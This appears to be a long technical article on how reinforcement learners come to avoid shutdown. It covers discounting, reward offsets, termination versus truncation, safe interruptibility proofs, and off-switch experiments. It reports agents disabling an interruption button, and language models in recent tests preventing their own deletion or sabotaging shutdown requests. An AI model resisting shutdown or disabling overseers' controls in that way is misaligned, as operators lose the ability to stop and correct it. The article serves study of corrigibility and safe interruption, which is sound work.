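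The warning also had to come early enough. In a task where a cart balances a pole, some fear models reacted only in the last five steps before a failure, when it was too late to save the pole. Lipton and colleagues extended the danger zone to 20 steps, which gave the learner time to correct itself. Similarly, a low value for the robot's warning state is useful only if the robot can still dodge from that state.

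The fear model did not always make the learner safer. In the Atari game Seaquest, it raised the score but left the death rate about the same. Lipton and colleagues suggest that the learner may have been trading lives for points.

### States that resemble shutdown

A neural network can also lower its value estimate for a state it has never visited. It uses the same parameters for many states, so an update that lowers its estimate for one tends to lower it for similar ones. A robot that has lost reward in a dark, locked storeroom, or during a temporary pause, may therefore predict little reward in similar states. If this lowers its estimate for the warning state, its first escape produces a positive prediction error even though its training data contains no shutdown.

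People can extend avoidance in this way even to things that don't look alike. In *Safe From Harm*, Dymond, Schlund and colleagues (2012) gave 90 volunteers mild shocks after a circle of one colour and none after another. One group learned by trial and error which key cancelled the shock. In another group, the experimenters also told people to press the key for a new colour. The researchers analysed only those in that group who had always pressed the right key, so none of them had ever felt a shock after the new colour.

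A third group had first learned to match colours to nonsense words, so that two colours went with the same word. After one of these colours was paired with shocks, people pressed the key when the other appeared as well. Avoidance reached similar levels in all three groups. But all the volunteers knew what the shock felt like, and used words and associations only to predict when it would come. A learner that has never gone through anything like shutdown has no such experience to generalise from.

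A designer can supply some of the missing training signal. In *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning*, the environment is a simulated sidewalk where death ends the run without a penalty. The learner receives 38 short sequences that approach a fatal spot and 38 that don't. It then gets a penalty whenever its last three views resemble the dangerous sequences closely enough.

Without the fear signal, runs lasted an average of 115 out of a possible 150 steps. The average rose to 129 with a low threshold for fear and to 135 with a middle one, but fell to 108 with a high threshold, at which only a very close match counted. The gains were modest, and the learners hardly ever reached their goal.

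A fear signal that is too broad can teach a learner to seek the outcome it was meant to avoid. An earlier version, which compared single images, did much worse for this reason. It gave a small penalty nearly all the time, so ending the run became the best way to stop the penalties, and the average fell to 61 steps.

### Foresight and habit

A learner may also predict a danger unlike any it has met. In a discussion on an AI safety forum, one participant used the anvil example to argue that designers would presumably build an agent to consider what might follow before it tries something, and to try it only if it wants to. Such an agent leaves the anvil alone because it can predict the result. It could likewise refuse an addictive drug because it predicts that the drug would change what it wants.

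The learner might acquire the knowledge behind the prediction, for instance by seeing anvils fall on other objects, or have it built in. Another participant doubted that reward learning explains the human fear of death at all, and some of that fear is probably innate.

So foresight can lead a learner to avoid shutdown. It is less clear whether the reward that follows makes this avoidance a reinforced habit that would continue without the foresight.

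The case that value prediction reinforces such an escape is strongest for algorithms that train on imagined experience. These learners use a model of their environment to generate steps that never took place, then update their value estimates as if those steps were real. If the robot's model predicts a 50% chance of shutdown when it carries on, half of its imagined attempts to carry on end in shutdown. Its estimate for the warning state falls to 5.5 without any real shutdown, and the next real dodge gives +3.5. The four-step argument still holds, because the robot has learned from its own forecast of a shutdown, and no update has responded to a final shutdown.

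A learner could also use a model to correct for a lucky survival. If the robot carries on and survives but knows that the outcome was a coin toss, it could update toward the average of both outcomes, 5.5, instead of the 10 it got. Moutoussis and colleagues suggest that anxious people may overdo a similar correction, treating a harmless visit to a feared place as a near miss, so that the visit strengthens their fear when it should weaken it. This is still a hypothesis, and its basis in the brain is unclear.

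The argument against such reinforcement starts with learners whose critic trains only on real experience. Suppose such a robot has a separate planner that foresees the danger and makes it dodge, while its critic still values the warning state at 10. The prediction error is −1 because, in the critic's data, dodging gives up a reward of 1 and gains nothing, so the update makes dodging less likely. After many dodges, the estimate settles at 9 and the error fades to zero, so dodging is neither reinforced nor discouraged. The robot keeps dodging as long as the planner is in control, but the behaviour was not established by reward.

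The long and productive future that follows a dodge isn't enough to reinforce dodging over carrying on. A policy-gradient learner without a baseline would credit the dodge with a return of 9, which strengthens it, but would credit an attempt at carrying on that it survived with 10. Reward after a choice reinforces that choice only if it exceeds what the learner would otherwise have predicted. For the dodge to meet that condition, the prediction has to account for the shutdown that didn't happen.

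Forecasting a shutdown can therefore train a habit of avoiding it only if the forecast affects the value estimate used in training. It quite plausibly would in a learner that uses one network for both planning and prediction. Planning and value learning may also be connected in animals, since Lloyd and Dayan cite evidence that model-based predictions can influence the dopamine signal.

Experimenters can tell habit from prediction by changing the outcome's value and watching whether the behaviour changes. Lloyd and Dayan report a study in which rats that had learned to avoid a shock later received shocks together with painkillers. Afterwards they made fewer avoidance responses, which suggests that they were acting on a prediction of the shock and not from habit alone. The dogs that kept jumping at a harmless buzzer seem to have acted more from habit, although Seligman and Johnston would say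 that they still expected a shock if they stayed. A similar experiment could disconnect the robot's off switch, let its world model learn that the switch no longer works, and test whether the robot still dodges at the next warning.

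## How do discounting and the zero point of reward set the price of shutdown?

When a shutdown is recorded, the learner loses the rewards it would have received later. The value of those rewards depends on the discount factor and on where zero lies on the reward scale, both of which engineers usually choose for other reasons. Neither setting matters if the shutdown leaves no record.

In the robot's warning state, carrying on pays 1 more than dodging right away, but it also puts the normal state at risk. Call the expected loss the *price* of shutdown. If p is the chance of shutdown and r is the reward per step in the normal state, that state is worth r/(1 − γ), and

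$$\text{price} = p\,\gamma\,\frac{r}{1-\gamma}$$

When p is one half and r is 1, dodging is better if γ/(2(1 − γ)) is more than 1, that is, if γ is above 2/3.

### The discount factor sets the size

| γ | Price | Dodge | Carry on, shutdowns recorded | Carry on, shutdowns unrecorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 2/3 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 0.9 | 4.5 | 9 | 5.5 | 10 |
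| 0.99 | 49.5 | 99 | 50.5 | 100 |

When shutdowns go unrecorded, carrying on scores exactly 1 more than dodging in every row, so no discount factor makes the robot dodge. Discounting can only change the size of a loss that is already in the data.

More generally, a robot facing a shutdown risk of p should dodge if γ is above 1/(1 + p). This threshold is one half for certain shutdown and about 0.99 for a 1% risk. Far-sighted learners therefore give up reward to avoid even small recorded risks.

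At γ = 0 the learner counts only immediate reward, so it has no incentive to give up any of that reward to avoid shutdown. Selection among many such learners may still favour those that do.

At the other extreme, some algorithms don't discount and instead maximise the average reward per step over the long run. If the data show a permanent shutdown as an endless run of zeros, the average falls to 0 however much reward the robot received beforehand, so no one-off reward is worth any risk of shutdown. If the data contain only the steps that the robot survived, carrying on still has the slightly higher average. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019) gives an example in which, for most ways of assigning rewards, the policies with the best long-run average avoid the terminal state.

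*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* uses a similar calculation for an agent that has already learned a goal. In its proof, the agent receives the shutdown state's reward once, while a state it can keep returning to gives its reward on every visit. Suppose the discounted number of visits is more than one. Then for any goal that favours shutdown, swapping the two states' rewards gives a goal that fits the training data equally well and favours staying on. With n such states, at least n out of every n + 1 goals lead the agent to avoid shutdown, so nine states give at least 90%. A state that the agent reaches on its fifth step and then never leaves meets the condition on visits once γ is above about 0.72, and a higher γ allows more distant states to meet it. The result depends on the proof's assumption that no reward is negative.

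### Discounting as a constant risk

γ can also be read as a chance of survival, which can make it seem that discounting itself teaches a learner about death. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (Fedus, Gelada and colleagues, 2019) builds on work by the biologist Peter Sozou, who discounted each future reward by the chance of surviving to collect it. If the risk is known and constant, γ is the chance that the run continues after each step, 1 − γ is the chance that it ends, and the chance of surviving t steps is γ to the power t. With a reward of 1 per step, a robot with γ at 0.9 expects a total of 10, the same as a robot that doesn't discount but has a 10% chance of stopping after every step.

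This built-in 10% risk applies equally after carrying on and after dodging, so no update can reinforce either action for reducing it. It only makes later rewards count for less, which weakens the reason to survive. If the world has more than a one in three chance of ending at each step whatever the robot does, the robot has so little future reward to lose that it should carry on, even with shutdowns recorded.

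Fedus and colleagues point out that a known, constant risk is a strong assumption. If the learner is unsure how high the risk is, the right discount can fall off much more slowly, as 1/(1 + kt), where k is the average risk. Psychologists call this *hyperbolic* discounting and have found it in humans, rats and pigeons. With k at 0.1, a reward 100 steps away keeps 9% of its value, compared with 0.005% if the risk is known to be 0.1. A learner that survives 100 steps probably faces a low risk, which makes the distant reward worth waiting for. Uncertainty about a background risk can therefore increase the discounted reward lost in a recorded shutdown.

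### The zero point sets the sign

A recorded shutdown with nothing after it counts as 0. Whether 0 is a loss or a gain depends on what the learner would otherwise have received.

Subtract 2 from every reward in the example, so that the normal state pays −1 per step and is worth −10. Then

$$Q(\text{carry on}) = -1 + 0.9 \times (0.5 \times (-10) + 0.5 \times 0) = -5.5$$

$$Q(\text{dodge}) = -2 + 0.9 \times (-10) = -11$$

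The robot now accepts the risk of shutdown, because taking it has a 50% chance of ending a stream of penalties. The risk used to lower the robot's expected return by 4.5 and now raises it by 4.5.

| Reward per normal step | Carry on | Dodge | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16.5 | 29 | Dodge |
| 1 | 5.5 | 9 | Dodge |
| 0 | 0 | −1 | Carry on |
| −1 | −5.5 | −11 | Carry on |

If shutdowns are unrecorded, the shift does not change the gap between carrying on and dodging. With 2 subtracted, carrying on totals −10 and dodging totals −11, so the gap is still 1.

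The reversal happens because every reward shifted while the value of shutdown stayed at 0. Suppose the engineers instead record shutdown as a lasting state whose reward shifts with the others, from 0 to −2 per step. That state is worth −20, carrying on is worth −14.5, and dodging is ahead by 3.5, as it was before the shift.

Martin and colleagues prove the corresponding results for AIμ, a version of AIXI that knows its environment from the start. Their Theorem 5 is the equivalence, mentioned earlier, between death and a permanent state with zero reward, which holds even though nothing in the agent explicitly represents that zero. If all rewards are bounded and non-negative, AIμ never takes an action that leads to certain immediate death (Theorem 7). If they are all bounded and negative, it takes such an action whenever it has one (Theorem 8).

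Certain death has a value of 0 because the agent receives no further percepts, and so no further reward. If rewards are non-negative, some other action has a value above 0, provided the agent has any action whose value isn't 0. If rewards are negative, every action that avoids certain death has a value below 0. Death is therefore the worst possible outcome when rewards run from 0 to 1 and the best when they run from −1 to 0. Martin and colleagues call this surprising because shifting the reward scale normally leaves an agent's behaviour unchanged.

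They tentatively suggest using the effect as a safety device. An agent with only negative rewards would destroy itself once it was capable enough to find a way, without anyone having to specify a forbidden act. They acknowledge that a suicidal agent is itself dangerous and would need a fairly safe way to end itself. The device would also require that the agent foresee the effect of shutdown or that its shutdowns be recorded. A plain Q-learner whose shutdowns went unrecorded would never learn that being off was better than staying on.

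Wyeth and Hutter examine a different rule, under which the agent treats the missing probability as ignorance and assumes the worst future that its rewards allow. Shifting all the rewards shifts that worst future too, so the reversal in Theorem 8 disappears. But the rule can still favor risk. Rewards in their perilous environment are always 1 or 2, so the worst possible future still gives a reward of 1 per step. Always taking the risky action is then worth 4/3, compared with 1 for the safe action. It was worth only 2/3 when death counted as 0. Wyeth and Hutter don't claim that such pessimism is justified.

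### Does adding a constant change behaviour?

The LessWrong user who raised the puzzle objected that adding a constant leaves the gradients unchanged. For rewards, this is true only if actions can't change the length of a run.

If every run lasts 100 steps whatever the learner does, adding 2 to each reward adds 200 to every undiscounted return. The differences between actions stay the same, and so does the best policy. If actions affect the length of a run, the same change adds 20 to the return of a 10-step run and 200 to that of a 100-step run, which favours actions that make runs longer.

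*Reward Centering* (Naik, Wan and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of a learner that receives a reward of −1 per step until it reaches a goal. The best policy takes the shortest route. Adding 1 to every reward makes all routes score 0, so the learner has no reason to reach the goal. In a task that never ends, adding a constant to every reward doesn't change which policies are best.

The user was therefore right about the case that prompted the question. A learner that never records its shutdown compares only futures in which it keeps running, so the constant cancels out.

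Adding a constant c to every reward can slow learning even where it can't change the best policy. It raises every value by c/(1 − γ), so adding 8 at a discount factor of 0.99 adds 800 to every estimate. Naik and colleagues trained Q-learning on an endless queue-management task after adding −8, −4, 0, 4 or 8 to all rewards, and found that it learned at very different rates. Their remedy, *reward centering*, subtracts a running estimate of the average reward, which made the five versions behave alike. *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (2025) found that centering also removes the harm from a large offset in deep reinforcement learning.

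Centering could also change how much a learner loses from being shut down. It brings the average reward to about 0, so the normal state is worth about 0. The robot would then lose nothing from a shutdown recorded as 0, as in the table's third row. Naik and colleagues warn that centering doesn't directly apply to tasks with endings, because it may change the task.

### Endings in the training code

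Engineers ran into these effects during ordinary training, not while studying shutdown. Most of the examples are from 2017 to 2020, and all involve the end of an episode, not a final shutdown.

The first concerns time limits. Training programs often stop a run after a set number of steps to give the learner fresh situations. They can record the stop as a true ending, with nothing after it, or as a cut-off, in which case the update still includes the estimated value of the last state:

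$$\text{target} = \begin{cases} r & \text{at a true ending} \\ r + \gamma V(s') & \text{at a cut-off} \end{cases}$$

In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) called it a common mistake to use true endings when the task itself has no time limit.

One experiment compared true endings with cut-offs in a small grid that had a prize of 50 in one corner and 20 in another. Each move subtracted 1 from the reward, and runs lasted three steps. The learner always headed for the nearest prize with true endings, even when it couldn't get there in time, but learned to go for the larger prize with cut-offs.

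Pardo and colleagues also trained a simulated one-legged robot called Hopper. With cut-offs, it learned from 200-step training runs to hop for at least a million steps. With true endings and the remaining time as an input, it learned to throw itself forward just before the limit. This gained some distance but would have led to a fall if the run had continued. The robot had little future reward to lose by falling because the run was almost over.

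Many walking tasks also include a *survival bonus*, a constant reward for every step until the robot falls. Engineers add it to help the robot learn to stay upright, but it also increases the reward lost when the run ends. According to *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning* (2018), the standard Humanoid task gave a bonus of 5 per step, so a figure that stood still for 1,000 steps earned nearly 5,000. Earlier work had set thresholds of 2,500 and 5,280 for success at the task. The paper's method tries small changes to the policy and moves in the directions that score well. With the bonus, it found policies that stood still for all 1,000 steps, because early attempts at walking led to falls. The researchers removed the bonus during training and put it back for evaluation.

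Removing the bonus doesn't always help. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) trained a two-legged walker with a different algorithm and bonuses of 0, 1 and 5, then compared the results without counting the bonus in the scores. The walker with no bonus tended to fall forward, and the one with a bonus of 5 balanced without taking a step. The default bonus of 1 worked much better than either. The same bonus can evidently help or hurt, depending on the algorithm and the other rewards.

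In imitation learning, the zero point caused a less obvious problem. In *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) studied methods in which a second network, the *discriminator*, classifies actions as the expert's or the learner's. The learner gets a higher reward when its actions look more like the expert's. One common formula makes this reward always positive and another makes it always negative, but both set the reward to 0 after an episode ends.

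The sign of the reward could by itself strongly affect what a learner did. Kostrikov and colleagues fixed an untrained discriminator at 0.5, so that every action earned the same positive reward and the learner got no information about the expert. The learner still scored about 1,000 on the Hopper task, roughly a third of the expert's score, because staying upright prolonged the run and so earned more reward. On tasks where a robot arm had to reach or push a block quickly, learners trained with the positive reward formula failed completely, even with 600 expert demonstrations.

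Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, called the two effects *survival bias* and *termination bias*. They worked out when a learner would rather loop than finish. Suppose each expert action pays R and any other action pays 0. Finishing earns a last R now, while looping earns nothing now and then R on every second step for ever. Looping is at least as good if

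$$\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma^2} \ge 1$$

which holds when γ is about 0.618 or more. Since engineers usually set γ close to 1, a learner with positive rewards has good reason never to finish.

Negative rewards had the opposite effect and biased learners towards ending the run, because that stopped the penalties. In simple grids where reaching the goal was the only way to end a run, this bias led learners to solve the task even with an untrained discriminator. When touching lava or opening the wrong door also ended the run, the same bias led them to settle on poor policies.

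Kostrikov and colleagues fixed the problem by having the discriminator assign a reward to the state after a run ends, instead of leaving it at 0 by default. Jena and colleagues found that this worked less well in tasks with several kinds of ending, because the learned reward didn't distinguish success from failure. They proposed a formula that can give either positive or negative rewards. Kostrikov and colleagues had already seen that a learner trained with this formula tends to end runs early, because the discriminator easily identifies the learner's behavior at the start of training and most rewards are then negative.

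Current software makes the choice about time limits explicit. *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024) describes an interface that reports *termination*, where the state reached ends the episode, separately from *truncation*, where time runs out. Its predecessor, OpenAI Gym, did not clearly separate the two. In the paper's example of a race, a car may cross the finish line on course for a crash if crossing counts as termination, but it learns to drive as though the race will continue if crossing counts as truncation.

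The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes Gymnasium as the standard interface for many environments. The newer library *Jaxnasium* (2026) uses the same two signals and stores the last observation of each run, so algorithms can still estimate that observation's value after a cut-off.

An operator's decision to switch a robot off is hard to classify as termination or truncation, because it may depend on what the robot was doing but need not mean that the task is over. Whoever writes the training code still has to pick one. For a robot in the normal state, reporting the stop as termination gives a prediction error of −9, while reporting it as truncation gives an error of 0.

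## Do interruptions that a learner survives teach it to resist?

They can, because a learner that resumes after a stop keeps getting updates, and those updates can respond to the reward it lost.

Suppose that carrying on in the warning state no longer risks shutdown. Half the time, operators instead pause the robot for ten steps without reward, and it then resumes in the normal state. Ten steps of discounting shrink the normal state's value from 10 to about 3.49, so

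$$Q(\text{carry on}) = 1 + 0.9 \times (0.5 \times 10 + 0.5 \times 3.49) \approx 7.07$$

Dodging is still worth 9. Each attempt that leads to a pause moves the robot's estimate for carrying on toward 4.14, and each attempt without a pause moves it toward 10. The estimate settles around 7.07, so the robot learns to dodge.

| What follows carrying on half the time | Learned value of carrying on | What the robot learns |
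|---|---|---|
| Pause of 2 steps | 9.15 | Carry on |
| Pause of 3 steps | 8.78 | Dodge |
| Pause of 10 steps | 7.07 | Dodge |
| Pause of 50 steps | 5.52 | Dodge |
| Recorded shutdown | 5.5 | Dodge |
| Final shutdown, no record | 10 | Carry on |

The learner loses less reward from a two-step pause than the extra 1 it gets for carrying on. It loses more from longer pauses, and loses nearly as much from a fifty-step pause as from a recorded shutdown.

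The paused steps have to be in the data, though. If the robot's clock also stops during the pause, its record goes straight from the warning state to the normal state, and carrying on appears to be worth 10, just as it does when a final shutdown goes unrecorded.

### Safe interruptibility

Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, asked how operators could repeatedly interrupt a learner without teaching it to prevent or seek interruptions. In their example, a warehouse robot earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying in a box from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside. The robot earns nothing on those trips, so it has more reason to stay indoors, even though its designers care more about the boxes outside. Deleting the interrupted trips from the data is likely to bias the learner in another way.

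Their remedy is to interrupt the robot by taking over its actions, without treating the interruption as part of the task. The policy that the robot ends up following is then a mixture:

$$\text{INT}_\theta(\pi)(a \mid h) = \theta_t I(h)\, \pi^{\text{INT}}(a \mid h) + (1 - \theta_t I(h))\, \pi(a \mid h)$$

Here π is the learner's own policy, and π^INT is the policy operators impose, such as standing still. I(h), which ranges from 0 to 1, is how strongly the history h warrants an interruption, and θ_t limits how often the interruption takes effect.

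A learner is *safely interruptible* if its own policy eventually becomes as good as the best policy for a world without interruptions, judged from the situations that the interrupted learner reaches. This has to hold for any I and any π^INT, with some schedule on which θ_t rises to 1. The strong version requires the gap in performance between the two policies to go to zero, while the weak version requires only that its average over time does. θ_t has to start below 1 because a robot that operators always stopped at a certain door would never learn what was behind it.

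The learner should come to act as if nobody would ever interrupt it again. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) describes the aim as learning how the environment works without learning the pattern of interruptions.

### Why Q-learning passes and Sarsa fails

Q-learning meets this definition, but a close relative called Sarsa doesn't. Their update rules differ only in the target toward which they move an estimate:

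$$\text{Q-learning:}\quad r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

$$\text{Sarsa:}\quad r + \gamma\, Q(s',a_{\text{next}})$$

Q-learning uses the highest estimate in the next state regardless of which action follows, while Sarsa uses the estimate for the action that does follow, even if an operator imposed it.

Suppose the operators pause the cleaning robot by taking over its controls. After carrying on, the robot is in the normal state, where it can *work* for a reward of 1 or *wait* for 0. Half the time, the operators make it wait ten times in a row.

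A Q-learner values working at 10 and waiting at 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. Its target for carrying on is 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10, whether or not the operators then make it wait. It learns that waiting is slightly worse than working, but not that carrying on leads to waiting. Its estimate for carrying on stays above 9, so the learner never learns to dodge the interruption.

A Sarsa learner values waiting much lower, because nine out of ten forced waits come just before another. Its estimate for waiting settles at about 4.74, so when the operators step in after the robot carries on, the target is 1 + 0.9 × 4.74 = 5.26. When they don't, the target is 10. The average is 7.63, which is below 9, so this robot learns to dodge.

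Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible in the strong sense if there are finitely many states, every state can be reached from every other, and the rewards are bounded. The learner must also keep trying every action in every state, while relying more and more on its best estimates. Final shutdown is excluded because the learner can't reach any other state from it. The theorem therefore covers only interruptions that the learner survives, and its guarantee holds only in the limit of endless learning.

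The proof that Sarsa fails uses a world with two states and a discount factor of 0.5. Without interruptions, the best policy earns 1 per step and is worth 2. But it passes through a state where operators interrupt at least half the time, which lowers its value to 1.75 or less. A policy that avoids that state earns 0.9 per step and is worth 1.8. Sarsa learns to avoid the state, so its policy is worth 0.2 less than the best uninterrupted policy.

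*Safe Sarsa* fixes this with a small change to the update, which now draws the next action from the learner's own policy instead of using the one the operator forced. In the example, the robot would have worked under its own policy, so the target goes back to 10.

Orseau and Armstrong also prove the weak version for an idealised agent that learns to act optimally in every deterministic computable world. They offer this as a counterexample to the idea that a superintelligent agent must resist shutdown.

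Operators sometimes want a learner to prepare for interruptions, though. If they stop a robot at two o'clock every night, they would like it to finish moving whatever it is carrying first. A safely interruptible learner acts as if interruptions never come, so it has no reason to do this. Orseau and Armstrong leave scheduled interruptions to future work.

### Giving the robot access to the switch

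So far, the robot could only avoid the place where interruptions happen. In the off-switch environment of Leike and colleagues, it can also disable them. A button off the direct path turns off the interruption tile, so the robot can press it and then cross the tile without being interrupted. The detour loses the robot only one point per extra step, while an interrupted robot misses the 50 points for reaching the goal and keeps losing a point at every step until the run ends.

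The robot therefore earns the most reward by pressing the button. Its designers want it to leave the button alone, so they also give it a safety score that it never observes, equal to its reward in runs without an interruption. Leike and colleagues tried two deep-learning agents, A2C and Rainbow, on this and similar tests. Both learned to collect the visible reward quite well but did badly on the hidden scores.

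Riedl and Harrison (2017), in *Enter the Matrix*, used plain Q-learning to train a robot in a small grid. The robot received 10 points for each step in one cell and lost 1 point for each step in any other. A simulated human walked around the grid and sometimes passed a red button. Pressing it put the robot under remote control, which moved it away from the rewarded cell in a random direction. The robot could disable the button by going to it and choosing a special action. Training lasted 10,000 trials of 1,000 steps each.

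| When the human used the button | Robot's reward per trial | Did it disable the button? |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 9,967 | No |
| Only after training | 5,655 | No |
| During training | 9,945 | Yes |

The robot that trained with interruptions learned to disable the button before starting work. Because of the detour, it earned 22 points less than it would have in a world without interruptions, but about 4,300 more than the robot that let the interruptions happen. The robot whose interruptions began only after training could also reach the button but didn't disable it, because it had never lost reward to an interruption while learning. This is what one would expect if earlier updates produced the resistance.

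Riedl and Harrison hid the lost reward from the robot. When the human pressed the button, the robot's sensors and controls switched to a simulation in which it was still in the rewarded cell, while the operators could move its real body. The robot left the simulation only once a copy of its policy had brought the body back to a rewarded cell. With this procedure, the robot never learned to disable the button.

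The return was important. In one version, the robot went straight back to the real world and had to use its own time to walk to the rewarded cell. It still did not disable the button in the original grid, but it did so every time when Riedl and Harrison moved the button one cell and removed the penalty for other cells. The full procedure prevented this in the modified grid too.

The unmodified experiment seems to contradict Orseau and Armstrong's theorem, since the robot that disabled the button was an ordinary Q-learner.

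### Overridden actions and changes of state

*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) reports the fullest test of how different algorithms respond to interruptions, and also suggests an explanation. It distinguishes the action a learner's policy selects from the action carried out. Langlois and Everitt trained four algorithms in a slightly changed version of the off-switch environment, each at least ten times, for at least ten million steps per run.

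| Algorithm | How it evaluates what comes next | Did it disable the off switch? |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | By the best available action | No |
| Virtual Sarsa | By an action drawn from its own policy | No |
| Empirical Sarsa | By the action carried out | Yes |
| Evolution strategies | By the total reward of a whole policy | Yes |

Virtual Sarsa uses the same update as Safe Sarsa, and Empirical Sarsa is ordinary Sarsa. Evolution strategies compare many variants of a policy and shift toward those that scored well, which is a form of selection. Virtual Sarsa's result was the least steady, since some runs switched back and forth between strategies. Langlois and Everitt attribute this to their fixed step size.

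Earlier work had attributed such differences to whether an algorithm is *on-policy* or *off-policy*. On-policy algorithms, such as Sarsa, learn the value of the policy they are following. Off-policy algorithms, such as Q-learning, can learn about the best policy while following another. Leike and colleagues had expected this distinction to predict which learners would adapt to interruptions.

According to Langlois and Everitt, whether a learner comes to resist interruption depends on what its algorithm is solving for. The equations behind Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa have no term for the override, so their solution is the best policy for a world in which every chosen action is carried out. Langlois and Everitt prove that both algorithms converge to that solution if they keep visiting every state and trying every action. Being on-policy doesn't by itself make a learner resist, since Virtual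 Sarsa is on-policy and still left the switch alone.

Empirical Sarsa accounts for overrides in later steps but not in the present one, so it learns to avoid places where operators will take over, or to disable the switch beforehand. Evolution strategies score a policy only by its total reward, so an override that lowers the total counts against the policy.

Q-learning ignores an interruption only if its data contain the action that was carried out, not the one it chose. Suppose the robot chooses "forward" and an operator holds it still. If the data contain "stay", Q-learning learns that staying leaves it where it is, and it still expects to get through by going forward. If the data contain "forward", it learns that going forward in this corridor often fails, so it has a reason to press the button, just as it would if rubble blocked the corridor.

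In the cleaning robot's case, the same ten lost steps have different effects depending on how they appear in the data:

| How the pause appears | Carrying on, Q-learning | Carrying on, ordinary Sarsa |
|---|---|---|
| As a change of state | 7.07 | 7.07 |
| As overridden actions | 10 | 7.63 |

Dodging is worth 9 throughout, so only the Q-learner with overridden actions carries on.

This probably explains Riedl and Harrison's result. Remote control moved their robot away from the rewarded cell. If the data recorded the move as the result of the robot's own choice, Q-learning could learn from the lost reward as it would from any other loss, and disabling the button prevented that loss.

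Overriding one learner can also change the state of the environment for another. El Mhamdi and colleagues imagine two self-driving cars on a narrow road. Adam, in the front car, often takes over and brakes, which slows both cars down. He doesn't brake when Bob's car is close behind, because he is afraid of a collision. Bob's car is rewarded for speed and slightly penalised for getting too close, so it learns to tailgate. Adam then becomes too afraid to take over, although he still can at any time. A safely interruptible algorithm in each car wouldn't be enough to prevent this, because Adam's braking is part of the traffic that Bob's car learns from.

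Policy-gradient learners are harder to classify this way. If the cleaning robot's update uses the full return, carrying on gets a return of 4.14 when a pause follows and 10 when none does. The average is 7.07 however the pause is recorded, so the updates favour dodging. Leike and colleagues say policy-gradient methods are not safely interruptible without modification. Orseau and Armstrong were unsure whether all algorithms that search for a policy directly could easily be made safely interruptible.

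### From pauses to final shutdown

Resistance learned from pauses can block a final shutdown even if the learner never generalises from pauses to permanent shutdown. In Riedl and Harrison's grid, the robot disabled the button to avoid losing a few steps of reward. If operators later wanted to use the same button to switch it off for good, the button would no longer work.

When the robot can only dodge, what it learns from pauses carries over to a final shutdown with the same warning, as does what it learns from recorded shutdowns. Both lessons fade slowly as the robot occasionally carries on and survives. With a step size of 0.1, it would take eleven survivals to raise the estimate from 7.07 to above 9, and with a 50% risk of shutdown on each attempt, only one robot in 2,048 would survive that many.

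If the final shutdown comes with a different warning from the earlier pauses, what the learner learned from them will help only if it generalises. A neural network may do so when both warnings share a feature, such as an operator reaching for a control panel. The learner also needs a response that works in the new situation. A robot that learned to stay out of a corridor has learned nothing useful against a shutdown by radio, unless it also learned something more general about operators and stopping. Pauses at least give a learner real losses to generalise from, as earlier shocks did for the volunteers in Dymond and colleagues' experiment.

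Pauses might also do the opposite and teach a learner that stops are harmless. With a two-step pause, carrying on is still worth 9.15, so the robot learns to go through with it. The operators could also compensate the robot for lost time. A reward of 6.51 at the start of each ten-step pause would cancel the loss exactly, and a larger one would make pauses worth seeking. Attempts to train a learner to be neutral about shutdown face the same difficulty of getting the balance right. If the warning for a final shutdown looks the same, a robot that has learned to accept pauses will go through with the shutdown too, because it falsely expects to resume.

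Training a learner to accept pauses may not teach it to accept a permanent stop if it can tell the two apart. The proof in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* suggests why. Training rewards don't determine how a learned goal values a shutdown state that never came up in training, and the proof treats the agent's goal as a random draw from all those that fit the rewards. Accepting every pause would then be weak evidence that the learner would accept final shutdown, because goals that favour staying on could fit the pause data equally well.

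The assumption of a random draw is probably too strong here. If a network represents pauses and final shutdowns in similar ways, training that changes how it values one is likely to affect the other. The proof can't show how large that effect is. *The Veto Variable* (2026) notes that the result is analytic, not experimental, and leaves open whether trained frontier systems represent shutdown as a cost.

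Recent tests suggest that some language models distinguish permanent stops from milder ones. In *SurvAIval*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models tools and put them in situations where a simulated person left them a decision about their own future. In 12 of these situations, the step the person needed would lead to the model's permanent deletion. Models prevented that step in 24% of runs. The rate fell to 12% when the researchers replaced deletion with a restricted mode that kept the model's configuration and data.

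Models also cited their own fate less often, in 3% of all runs instead of 10%, but still cited their task in 12%. Individual models differed widely from the average. The rate for Claude Haiku 5.5 dropped by 39 percentage points, but the rate for Gemini 3.1 Pro hardly changed. According to Zhang and colleagues, earlier experiments by Jeremy Schlatter and others found that models that already sabotaged shutdown did so modestly more often when told they would never run again.

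If a model distinguishes pauses from deletion, its acceptance of pauses is weaker evidence that it would accept deletion. But a restricted mode is not a pause, and the researchers didn't train any of the models on restricted modes or pauses, so the results can't show whether experience with interruptions taught the models anything.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) raises a related doubt about Schlatter's experiments. The models had a task to complete, and nothing indicated that shutdown would do more than interrupt it. They may have resisted only to finish the task, so their resistance doesn't by itself show that they would resist permanent shutdown.

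A model can respond differently even to the same kind of stop, depending on the setting. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) inserted stop requests into recordings of agents at work and tested how seven models responded. Qwen 3.8 27B failed to comply with 0.9% of the requests during software repair tasks and 11.7% during command-line tasks. If compliance varies this much between two kinds of computer work, there is little reason to assume that a model that complies with pauses will also comply with deletion.

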